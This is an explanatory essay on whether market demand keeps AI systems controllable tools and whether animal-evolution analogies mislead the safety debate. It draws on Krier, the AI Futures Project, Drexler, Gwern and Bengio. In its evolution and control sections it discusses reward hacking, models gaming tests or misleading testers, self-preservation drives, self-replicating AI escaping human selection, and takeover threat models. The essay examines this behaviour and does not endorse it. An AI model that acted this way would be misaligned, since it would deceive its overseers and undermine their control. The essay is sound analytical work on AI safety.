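# Will AI systems remain tools shaped by market demand, and do comparisons with evolved animals mislead the safety debate?

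## Tools, agents and the claims in dispute

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. One long-running dispute in the field is about what AI systems will be like as they grow more capable. Some writers expect products that stay useful and obedient because customers pay for those qualities. Others expect systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, and they often argue from what biologists know about animals. Both sides talk about "tools" and "agents", but they don't always mean the same things. The example of a refund desk is enough to clarify these terms.

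A shop could use an AI system for customer service in two ways. The system could read a complaint, check the order and suggest a £40 refund for a clerk to approve or reject, or it could decide on refunds and pay them itself, with nobody reviewing individual cases. Firms already sell both. Salesforce, a business software company, advertises agents that can process refunds with no human involved if the buyer's permissions allow it. The translation company DeepL describes an agent that checks a customer's subscription against the refund policy, then handles the cancellation and refund. Whether DeepL's agent acts alone or waits for a person's approval depends only on how the buyer configures it.

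A *tool* is a system that works only on a task a person sets and leaves the decision to act with that person. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes a similar distinction. It does not count a simple chatbot as an agent, and it lists refund approval among the tasks that suit one. The two categories overlap, because a shop can use an agent as a tool if it hands over cases one at a time and makes the final decision on each payment. Séb Krier, who works at Google, wrote "Agents can still be tools" in a post that the blog New Savanna (2025) reproduces.

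*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person approving each step, and it comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A clerk who works through complaints and calls on the system for help is an operator, while one who watches the system send out payments is an observer. The same software could serve both clerks, so the paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from both capability and the range of things a system can do. In the paper's example, an agent with only a calculator may run unsupervised, while an agent that can do many things may stop to ask at every step.

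Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a six-step scale adapted from self-driving cars, from no autonomy to full autonomy, and point out the drawbacks of each step up. A system saves labour by acting with less frequent or weaker direction, so a business that uses it to save labour also has less oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that most AI agents are still below the top of such scales. The degree of autonomy can also vary within one job. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to sort the decisions in coding sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

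None of this amounts to a *drive*, a lasting motive, such as self-preservation, that operates across situations and not only within an assigned task. The refund agent has a goal while there are refunds to settle, but that does not mean it wants anything when the queue is empty. If the same system tried to stop its operators from switching it off whether it was paying refunds, booking deliveries or translating letters, that would be evidence of a drive. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that for now people mostly set the goals of AI agents, leaving the systems free to choose sub-goals and plans. They add that the general idea of agency does not require goals to come from outside.

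In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a similar distinction between two senses of "goal": the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same across contexts, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. He also argues that even deception requires a "locus of interest", something whose future copying depends on whether the deception works, and that a deployed language model has none. By that standard, no trained model could deceive for its own ends, however it behaved, until it took part in some process of replication. Under a definition based on behaviour across situations, experiments could test whether a model does so.

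Some scholars object to the word "agent" itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves agency for beings that act with forethought, intention and self-reflection, and she rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and therefore not a tool. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency arises in social relations and is not a property inside a model. They warn that talk of "agentic" models can move blame from companies to software. Others treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and see little reason to deny a sponge larva or a robot vacuum cleaner a small degree of agency. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also uses a sliding scale, with less user input at higher levels. The dispute matters for deciding who is responsible when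 a refund system wrongly pays a refund, but it does little to predict how the system will behave. Researchers who test agents tend to set the dispute aside. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email and run commands on a computer, uses the word without making claims about inner experience.

### How a language model is made

Most current agents run on a language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that turns text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers make these models in two main stages.

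In pretraining, developers have the model predict how each passage in an enormous body of human writing continues. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A probability of 1 in 100 gives an error of about 4.6, and a probability of 9 in 10 gives about 0.1. A procedure called gradient descent works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats this for the next batch of text. Without anyone writing rules of grammar or conduct into it, the model learns to continue human text of every sort, including text by and about people who want money, power and a long life.

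Next, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The scores may come from a program that checks whether code runs, or from people's ratings, often through a second model trained to predict those ratings. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy adds that companies also test versions on large numbers of users and keep the ones that bring more people back each day.

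People choose the training text, the tasks, the scoring and the version that goes on sale, and customers choose what to pay for. Developers judge the system's behaviour and let the training procedure find parameters that produce what they want, rather than setting each parameter themselves. Boudry compares developers to dog breeders, who for thousands of years selected the animals they liked with no knowledge of genetics, and he grants that this approach carries some risk. In the shop's case, a developer can reward correct refunds in testing but cannot tell from the scores alone whether the system learned to follow the refund policy or to satisfy whatever the test checks.

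### Two claims, separately

*Market selection* is the process by which buyers' choices and developers' profits decide which AI systems companies build, keep and copy. The first claim in dispute is that market selection will keep AI useful and controllable. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues this briefly. A model "reproduces" if its buyers are happy, because their money pays for the next generation and their example brings in other buyers. That pushes models towards usefulness, but also towards sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The post concedes that both effects already show. It worries more about armies, which will pay for models that help them kill but also prize obedience. It therefore sees the danger in the people who give the orders,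 and calls the pressures on the models themselves "relatively benign".

This prediction holds only if buyers value control more than what they could gain by giving it up, and only if they can tell whether a system is controllable. Sales figures and product decisions are the obvious evidence on both points, and facts about animals are barely relevant.

The second claim, about method, is that evolved animals are the wrong reference class for predicting what an AI agent will want. A *reference class* is the group of known cases from which one predicts a new case, as an insurer predicts a new driver's accidents from the record of drivers of the same age. Animals come to mind first because every intelligence known before computers was an animal's. Karpathy argues that natural selection favoured survival in a dangerous physical world, whereas "commercial evolution" favours solving the problem and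 getting the user's approval. In *The Resource Frame*, an AI Prospects essay revised in January 2026, Eric Drexler calls the animal comparison the "creature frame" and proposes replacing it with a picture of AI as a pool of capabilities that people combine and direct.

Either claim can hold without the other. Even if AI systems have no animal drives, such as a will to survive, a shop may find it cheaper to remove the clerk and its competitors may follow, leaving people with less control over the payments. Drexler accepts the method claim but rejects the comfort that some people draw from it. He argues that systems selected to please people could damage human judgement and agency on a catastrophic scale, and he gives social media feeds as an example of software that causes harm while doing what its makers selected it to do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2040, argues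 in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that companies will choose what the market wants over the safer path, an argument that also doesn't depend on comparisons with animals.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. Animals might be an excellent guide to AI and the market claim might still be true, because some animals live under human selection. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that the market weeds out unsuccessful AI systems, and that the domestication of animals is the better analogy for what results. Because this defence of the market claim rests on an animal comparison, a writer who relies on it can dismiss comparisons with wild animals as a mistake of method, but not all animal comparisons.

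### Three arguments from evolution

The word "evolution" covers three different arguments in this debate, and a good reply to one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most familiar comparison takes animals as a guide to what an intelligent system wants. Self-preservation is basic in animals because, as Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* explains, an organism generally has to stay alive to pass on its genes, with a few exceptions such as the honeybee's suicidal sting. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich trace to Zador and LeCun a simple objection to expecting the same of AI: AI systems did not come from natural selection, so there is no reason to expect drives for dominance in them. This objection removes one cause of such drives but does not rule out others. Drexler himself names imitation as one, since a model that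 has learned from human writing can reproduce the conduct of people who seek power or fear death. He thinks that patterns learned this way depend on context and are easier to change than a built-in drive. That is plausible, but he bases it on how training works and reports no test of it. Another possible cause is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation.

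Another argument uses evolution as a model of how training produces goals. Natural selection in effect scored organisms by their surviving offspring, but it didn't produce creatures that think constantly about offspring. It produced creatures with hunger, fear and curiosity, which tended to lead to offspring in the environments where they evolved. The Human Progress essay on HAL 9000 makes this point and reaches a reassuring conclusion. The worrying version of the argument is that a model scored on correct refunds may come to pursue something that merely accompanied them during training. Here the comparison predicts a gap between the score and the goal, but not a wish to survive.

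Drexler's list of differences between evolution and training also bears on this argument. Gradient descent draws information even from poor intermediate versions, whereas an organism that fails contributes nothing further. AI developers select parameters, architectures, training procedures and data, and they don't score individual systems on whether they persist. Research groups copy one another's inventions, while bats will never acquire the wings of birds. These differences are strong evidence against an inherited survival drive, but weaker evidence against a gap between score and goal, because training can raise a score efficiently without determining what the model learns to do to raise it. Karpathy, who rejects the animal comparison, nevertheless describes models that acquire an urge to guess what task they are in so as to collect its reward, and others that crave the average user's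 approval, though presumably no developer asked for either trait.

The remaining argument is that natural selection may act on AI systems themselves. Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies, and those members need not be biological. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry recounts his and Friederich's reply that the argument is not compelling as it stands.

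Much of this exchange depends on who decides which copies persist. As long as developers and customers decide, selection among AI systems looks more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. If systems copied themselves and competed with nobody in charge of the outcome, the biologists' theory would apply to them directly. Boudry accepts this and allows that millions of rounds of such selection could produce unified systems with drives of their own. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His version of the method claim therefore applies to AI systems only while people build and choose them, and no longer covers any that escape that choice and multiply.

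## The 2026 dispute over AI 2040: does buyers' demand keep AI controllable?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China that bans runaway AI development and delays superintelligence until 2040, giving researchers a decade to learn how to make it safe. Private companies would keep building AI, but they would have to disclose their research, and auditors would inspect data centres. TheZvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that the group expects superintelligence around 2030 by default. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals.

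Krier, who works on policy for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, replied with nine objections. Most concern economics, diplomacy and the power such a plan would give governments. The seventh, which the AI Futures Project quotes in full in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, concerns what AI is. Krier calls the picture behind the plan the "Sand God" view. He says it assumes that AI systems have drives, that they are inherently misaligned (they pursue aims nobody intended), and that instrumental convergence makes an AI takeover inevitable. He thinks a person can expect extremely capable AI and still doubt that the capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own".

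### Drives, motives and the word "unitary"

The AI Futures Project first defended describing AI models as having motives. It said that engineers at the leading laboratories do this all the time because taking the "intentional stance" is useful and predictive. The phrase, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever that helps predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program does this when they assume it wants to protect its queen.

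Krier did not dispute this. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he told the economists Benzell and Fradkin that intentional language about models can be descriptively useful. His only complaint was that people lack good ways to tell when it fits and when it misleads. Successfully predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having aims also does not show that it has a drive, since the chess program seeks nothing once the game is over. Researchers can use the intentional stance to look for aims that persist across unrelated tasks, but they may not find any.

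The project answered Krier's point about a "unitary entity" by saying that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this misreads Krier. He takes "unitary" to mean that each system's goals are coherent enough for people to treat it as a single agent, however many systems there are. His reading fits the sentence better, since Krier was writing about the form capability takes. A world with a thousand AIs, each with lasting goals of its own, would still be the kind Krier doubts. The project also linked to an earlier account of its reasoning about AI goals but described it as mostly obsolete, so it offered no current argument on the point in dispute.

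A reader commenting on Boudry's essay argued that agents with a fairly coherent identity and long-lasting goals will probably arrive soon, because chatbots have given way to agents that pursue goals for an hour or so, and the length of the tasks they can manage keeps growing. This argument conflates the length of a task with the persistence of a goal, since an agent could spend a month on an assigned job and then stop. But a month-long job does give the agent more occasions to protect its own progress, and an operator watching it might find it hard to tell a persistent worker from a system with a drive.

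Krier is less certain than his objection suggests. In September 2025 he wrote that treating future AIs as a separate species with its own goals feels like a category error, though he thought it "not impossible". In the interview he accepted that general drives towards survival and resources could become prominent in trained models in some futures. He thinks current models probably don't have these drives, but concedes that this is hard to prove because a critic can always reply that the models are hiding them.

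In the discussion below the reply, one of its authors suggested that the real disagreement was over whether superintelligence will exist at all. Krier had already rejected that explanation in his seventh objection. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he can imagine a superintelligence that stays controllable and serves its user, and that someone could still use it to cause enormous harm. The two sides do disagree about capability and speed, but this explains only part of their dispute about drives.

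Several readers complained that the reply treated ordinary disagreements as false statements. Two days after publishing it, the project decided that the reply had been needlessly combative. It softened the wording and removed two items from its list of Krier's alleged misrepresentations, but stood by its views.

The project's most important reply to Krier came in its answer to a different objection, that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error. The project said that companies do learn by trial and error today, but that in the end they will choose what the market wants over what is safer or better for society. This directly contradicts Krier's view of what markets do.

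### The market argument, step by step

Krier has not laid out his case as a formal argument, but his posts, his interview and his essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* supply its parts:

1. Leading models cost so much to train that developers must eventually earn the money back from people who use them.
2. The people and firms who pay want systems that do what they ask and nothing else.
3. Cost pushes developers towards many specialised systems, and away from a single agent that does everything.
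4. The research that makes models more capable also produces better ways to control them.
5. So the systems that companies build and keep will mostly be controllable, and societies can deal with the remaining failures as they appear.

Both sides accept that developers have to sell. Krier grants that investors have funded losses so far, but thinks that cannot continue indefinitely. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that a company buying a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year could go bankrupt if its growth came a year late. In a November 2025 post, which New Savanna reprinted as *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), Krier argues that people imagine AIs "doing things for their own sake" because they think only about research and ever larger models and forget the customers, budgets and efficiency targets that shape what companies make. The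 AI Futures Project also expects companies to follow the market, but thinks this will lead to a worse outcome than Krier expects.

The main disagreement is therefore about what buyers want. Krier says in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers and their customers both have an interest in agents that resist attack, don't do strange things nobody asked for, and don't engage in *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom TheZvi quotes, similarly expects progress on alignment and control to continue because they are useful properties in a product.

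The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller business case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth deploying, and they cite self-driving cars as a market that rewards safety. The industry's history fits this argument reasonably well. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, outlasted both.

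But customers weren't solely responsible for this. California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits after the accident, which took the cars off the road before passengers had much chance to stop using them. A car crash is also unusually easy to see, and buyers can only reward control they can observe. If a shop's refund agent had learned to pass the developer's test instead of following the refund policy, it might look excellent for a year, and the shop would renew the contract.

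The pedestrians in Arizona and San Francisco weren't customers either. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. Tabarrok acknowledges externalities but proposes the rule of thumb that if nobody will pay for something, it probably isn't very important. TheZvi replies that you learn little from the absence of demand alone, and much more from knowing why it is absent. With an externality, demand is absent because the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A shop has good reason to pay for an agent that doesn't lose the shop's money, but much less reason to pay extra for one that never harms strangers, unless a court or regulator makes the shop liable.

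TheZvi also raises a problem that would remain even if every system did exactly what its buyer asked. Firms that hand more decisions to AI may outcompete those that don't, until AI systems are making most of the decisions that matter. "Controllable" can mean that a system follows its instructions or that people still make important decisions, and the market argument tends to blur this distinction. Demand for obedient products supports the first kind of control but may well work against the second, because a buyer who trusts a system has less reason to keep checking it.

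### Does cost favour many small systems?

Krier argues for specialisation partly on cost, and told Benzell and Fradkin that running the largest model on every small query wastes money, just as it is wasteful for a model to do arithmetic itself when it could call a calculator. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten. A single central model, for example, would have trouble predicting how one legal department handles its files. Krier therefore expects scaffolds, the software that connects a model to private data, tools and permissions, to remain valuable and to change as models improve.

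Fradkin objected that most people who use agents with scaffolds seem to rely on one of two general products, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and that those seem to be good enough. He added that a capable general model could recognise when it needs a calculator and use one unaided. Krier answered that software engineers are an unusual group, that most law departments don't work this way, and that even these products call on sub-agents and outside tools behind the scenes. They are describing the same products, which Fradkin sees as one general agent that uses tools and Krier as a collection of parts.

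Specialised products would also be weaker evidence about drives than Krier's argument needs. A legal assistant, a shopping assistant and a refund agent may all run on the same underlying model with different scaffolds. If training had given that model a tendency to mislead its testers, all of those products could inherit it. A variety of products protects against shared faults only if the underlying models also differ. Krier does expect an ecosystem of models from different companies and states, but the low cost of reusing one good model makes that less likely.

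### Do better models bring better control?

Krier draws partly on his own experience. He came to AI in 2017 after reading books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which led him to expect that specifying human values to a machine would be extremely hard. People at the time gave examples like a robot that is told to clean a room and throws the baby out with the rubbish. Language models turned out to understand such instructions quite well, and he now thinks alignment has gone much better than he expected a decade ago. He cites chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, as one sign that the remaining problems are tractable.

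That is evidence against the older fears about literal-minded machines, but weaker evidence against concerns about reward hacking, where a model may understand what its developers want and still pursue a high score. Krier acknowledges that reward hacking persists and that training has produced behaviour developers did not anticipate. Since developers have strong commercial reasons to remove reward hacking, its persistence suggests that buyers can want a property for years before anyone works out how to supply it.

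The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests. Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned about making Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, safe by pausing AI in 2023. The AI Futures Project largely agrees that safety research needs capable models to study, so it recommends pausing only once AI systems match top human experts. It worries that without a slowdown, developers would have at most a few months to try out ways of controlling much stronger systems before depending on them. Its plan would give them ten years. Krier expects courts, regulators, old computer systems and construction to slow the pace of change, and society to adapt to new AI-related attacks as it did to spam. Learning from failures is a reasonable policy if he is right about the pace, but if the project is right, buyers may not have time to reject a bad product before a more capable one replaces it.

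Krier also argues that AI activity stays under human direction even when machines mostly trade with each other. In his example, someone tells an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system pays a second agent to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the metals, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor. Nearly all of the economic activity passes between machines, but it remains "tethered" to what the person wanted at the start. Krier says this holds provided that AI systems remain broadly aligned and follow instructions. Whether they will is the point in dispute, so the example isn't evidence that AI will stay controllable. It shows what an economy of obedient agents might look like, with machines making the choices about mines, reactors and data centres after a single human decision.

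Krier would reply that human economies already run on delegation. Shareholders and business owners can't watch everyone who works for them, so they rely on audits, contracts, incentives and backups instead of waiting for perfectly trustworthy employees. He would extend the same methods to AI, and he assumes that some people will train agents to do harm. This is a serious answer to the demand for perfect alignment, but it relies on laws and institutions as well as buyers, which makes it an argument for well-supervised markets rather than for market demand alone.

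### The older case against the animal comparison

Krier's doubts about drives have a longer history. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, because being able to find the means to a goal is different from wanting that goal. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made an evolutionary version of the argument in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They traced animals' drives for survival and dominance to natural selection, which AI systems have not undergone. As Boudry recounts, Jerry Kaplan recently concluded that a superintelligent AI would sit and wait for input.

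Separating intelligence from motives removes a bad reason to fear AI but doesn't show that AI is safe, because if intelligence is compatible with any goal, it is compatible with dangerous ones. Whether a system waits for input depends on how someone has set it up. If a firm connects an agent to its inbox and leaves it running, the agent gets input around the clock.

Karpathy asked what pressures shape language models, if not those that shaped animals. An animal in the wild faces many tasks, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution strongly favors all-round competence. Failing at a task does not eliminate a model, and Karpathy expects a model's abilities to be uneven, strong where training and customers reward them and weak elsewhere. He also describes a model as lacking an animal's continuous life, since it starts up from fixed parameters, processes text and ends. He admits that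 the contrast is less clear because models learn from human writing.

Karpathy infers all this from how developers train and sell models, and reports no experiment on the models' motives. But his method is better than picking one animal as a comparison, because it requires examining separately what each pressure rewards. If models become good mainly at what developers and buyers measure, they should become obedient where obedience is measured, but his account gives no particular reason to expect obedience in situations that nobody tests.

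### Creatures, resources and the burden of proof

Drexler, to whom Krier refers his readers, developed the contrast into a general account in his January 2026 AI Prospects essay. He calls the animal comparison the creature frame and his alternative the resource frame. The creature frame, he says, leads people to expect a unified agent that looks after itself and resists limits. He mainly argues that much of what organisms need in order to exist, such as reproducing, staying alive continuously and acting to survive, is optional for AI. People can copy a model, start it for one task and shut it down afterwards, or leave it idle for a month without harming it.

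On this account, even learning from experience does not require a persistent self. Drexler gives the example of a fleet of machines that share updates from what each one encounters. The fleet accumulates knowledge without any machine needing to care about its own survival.

Drexler then describes how people could organise very capable systems without building an independent agent. AI models draft and compare alternative plans, people choose one, other models carry it out within limits on their authority and resources, and others check the results. In the refund shop, one model might draft several refund policies and another estimate what each would cost, and the manager would pick one. A payment system would then settle claims up to £50, with no access to the rest of the accounts, while a checking system sampled its payments for mistakes. The arrangement limits what each part may do but not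 how intelligent it may be, and Drexler thinks it could extend to superintelligence. It resembles the services model he published in 2019. He says it would reduce risk but not eliminate it.

Drexler's claims in the essay are much more modest than "AI will stay a tool". He argues that current development doesn't produce a foundational survival drive by default, that the creature frame directs safety work at the wrong risks, that the resource frame describes AI better, and that people can build very capable AI that remains steerable and helps with safety. He explicitly does not claim that AI systems cannot pursue goals, that instrumental convergence is wrong where its conditions hold, that AI poses no serious risks, or that capable systems are automatically safe.

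He then argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof. To show that advanced AI is dangerous by nature, they would need to establish that *every* sufficiently capable system develops dangerous autonomy, while he needs only to show that *some* designs and ways of developing them avoid it. This is logically correct, because one safe superintelligent design would refute the claim that all superintelligent designs are dangerous.

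Drexler's existence claim is that a safe design is possible, whether or not a company releases it. It does not follow that the capable systems companies build and release will be safe. Reassurance about the future requires that all of those systems be safe, or at least that the rest of society can contain the exceptions, so a single uncontained exception is enough to justify worry. This reverses the asymmetry in the existence claim, which a single safe design would prove.

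In a hypothetical case where each of 100 developers independently had a 2% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such release would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though an average of 98 developers would have done everything right. One dangerous release need not be a disaster. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the others, and Krier relies on institutions to do much the same. But their reassurance then depends on evidence that this defence would work, and the existence of safe designs elsewhere isn't enough to show that.

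It is also doubtful that many of Drexler's opponents hold the universal claim he attributes to them. The AI Futures Project clearly doesn't, since its Plan A scenario depends on safe designs being possible. In that scenario, private companies gradually solve the alignment problem and people eventually hand over control to superintelligent systems they have reason to trust. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, comes closer to holding the claim. In remarks that TheZvi reproduces, he says that pushing on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods is hopeless and that the honest course is to back off. A working example of Drexler's architecture built with modern methods would be strong evidence against Soares's view, but it would not answer the AI Futures Project's complaint about companies.

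Drexler says that safety requires deliberate design, and in a note he lists profit maximisation among the ways goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour could arise, so he doesn't assume that companies will choose well. His architecture also slows work down, because the work has to wait wherever a person chooses between plans. Krier observes in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that when machines do 95% of a job, the remaining 5% can set the speed of the whole, and that this remainder includes anything requiring human time. He is writing about the development of AI models, and offers this as a reason to doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. The same delay also gives a company a reason to buy a system that doesn't stop to ask.

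## Coding agents: do economic returns favour autonomy?

People were already disputing in 2012 whether customers would pay for AI that acts without asking. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He thought the group had overlooked a safer possibility he called "tool" AI.

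Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one for a driver to accept or ignore. He argued that tools and agents both first work out which action would do best on some measure, and differ only in whether they report that action or carry it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all the software he knew of could run that way.

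However, if programmers can leave out the execution step, they or their customers can also put it back. Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that security measures should stop such launches. That answer fits a reckless programmer better than it fits a shop manager who lets a refund agent pay small claims because the clerk has approved the last 500 without a change. Karnofsky himself suggested that people could let a tool skip human review of particular steps once those steps had proved to work. He was writing about data collection, but a shop could reason the same way about payments.

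### Gwern's reply

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. Agents would be worth more to buyers because nobody would have to wait for a person's approval, and they would also become more intelligent.

The commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and software for the rest, then making the software k times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of

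1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

However large k becomes, this factor can't exceed 1/h. Suppose that for each refund, software takes nine minutes to check the order and the policy, and a clerk takes one minute to approve the payment. Removing the clerk would save 10% of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster and the clerk stays, the software's part takes 5.4 seconds and the clerk's minute makes up 92% of the total time. Removing the clerk would now make refunds 12 times faster, so the shop has much more to gain by doing without one.

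Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed as long as the overseer remains involved. People can also add errors. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters chose most of the moves at first, but players later mainly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, teams increasingly lost through human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

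The argument is strongest where speed decides who wins, as in trading or war. A customer may not care whether a refund takes five seconds or a minute, but the shop would still save the clerk's wages by using an agent. Gwern also grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the commercial pressure would remain.

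Gwern's technical argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the largest refund a manager will approve, somewhere between £0 and £1,000. If it can choose its questions, it asks whether the manager would approve £500, then £250 or £750 depending on the answer, and finds the limit to within £1 after about ten questions. It may need about a thousand claims if it has to learn from whichever ones arrive. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Its developers first trained it to predict human players' moves, and it then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and trying positions that the human records didn't contain.

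He adds a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match anything a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to stop acting, which is a lot to assume in a debate about control.

Gwern's technical argument supports less autonomy than it seems to, because many of the "actions" he lists happen inside a computation or during training, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which examples to study next. A system can make all of these choices and still leave a person to decide what to do with its answer. Language models also learned a great deal from a fixed body of text that they did not choose, which fits poorly with the idea that intelligence requires agency. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3, an early large language model trained this way, could imitate agents. This suggests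 that tools may be more capable than he expected in 2016, but also that they may contain patterns of behaviour copied from agents.

The commercial argument doesn't depend on any of this, and others have since adopted it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Krier also starts from what customers want, but he expects them to reward control.

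### Two designs that avoid an independent agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI need not take the form of a single agent. He describes a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, that together could do anything a general agent could. Some of these services would develop new ones. One service might translate documents, another design a circuit and a third test the design, and none would need a goal that outlasted its task. Gwern lists the work as further reading and summarises it as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

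Drexler's services can take actions, so many of them would count as agents under the definition used here. He addresses the problem of the slow clerk by having people set limits in advance, like the £50 cap on the refund shop's payment system, instead of approving every step. This removes much of the delay that Gwern describes, but someone then has to resist raising the cap to £500 when the year's results look good.

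In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues went further and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would not be an agent. It would have no goals of its own and would take no actions in the world. One part of the system would form theories that could explain what people have observed, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver and then decide what to do.

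Bengio and colleagues presented this as a research plan, not a finished system. As an adviser, a Scientist AI would face the competition that Gwern describes, because a rival could connect an equally good predictor to something that acts on its answers. They also propose using it as a guardrail. Before another company's agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and would block it if that chance was too high. In that role it doesn't have to beat agents in the market, as long as it makes checking them cheap enough for firms to pay for.

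### When does a firm keep its reviewer?

Suppose a firm can have a person check each of an agent's decisions before it takes effect. Let c be the cost of one check, including any delay. Let Δp be the added chance of a harmful error if nobody checks, L the loss from such an error, and s the share of that loss that the firm itself bears. A firm that considers only money keeps the check while

s × Δp × L > c.

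The following figures are invented: c = $5, Δp = 0.001 and L = $10,000. If the firm bears the whole loss (s = 1), each check saves it an average of 0.001 × $10,000 = $10. The check costs $5, so the firm keeps the reviewer.

If the firm bears only 30% of the loss, the same check saves it $3 but costs $5, so the firm removes the reviewer. The other $7 of expected harm falls on customers or strangers. Removing the check saves $5 but adds $10 of expected harm, so society loses $5 on average each time the agent acts.

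Better AI can give a firm reason to drop the reviewer even where the law makes the firm pay for all the losses. If Δp falls to 0.0002, a check prevents only $2 of expected loss and no longer justifies its $5 cost. On these figures, society gains $3 from dropping the check. A buyer who gives up control may therefore be behaving sensibly, and the market argument depends on whether the buyer's estimate of Δp is right.

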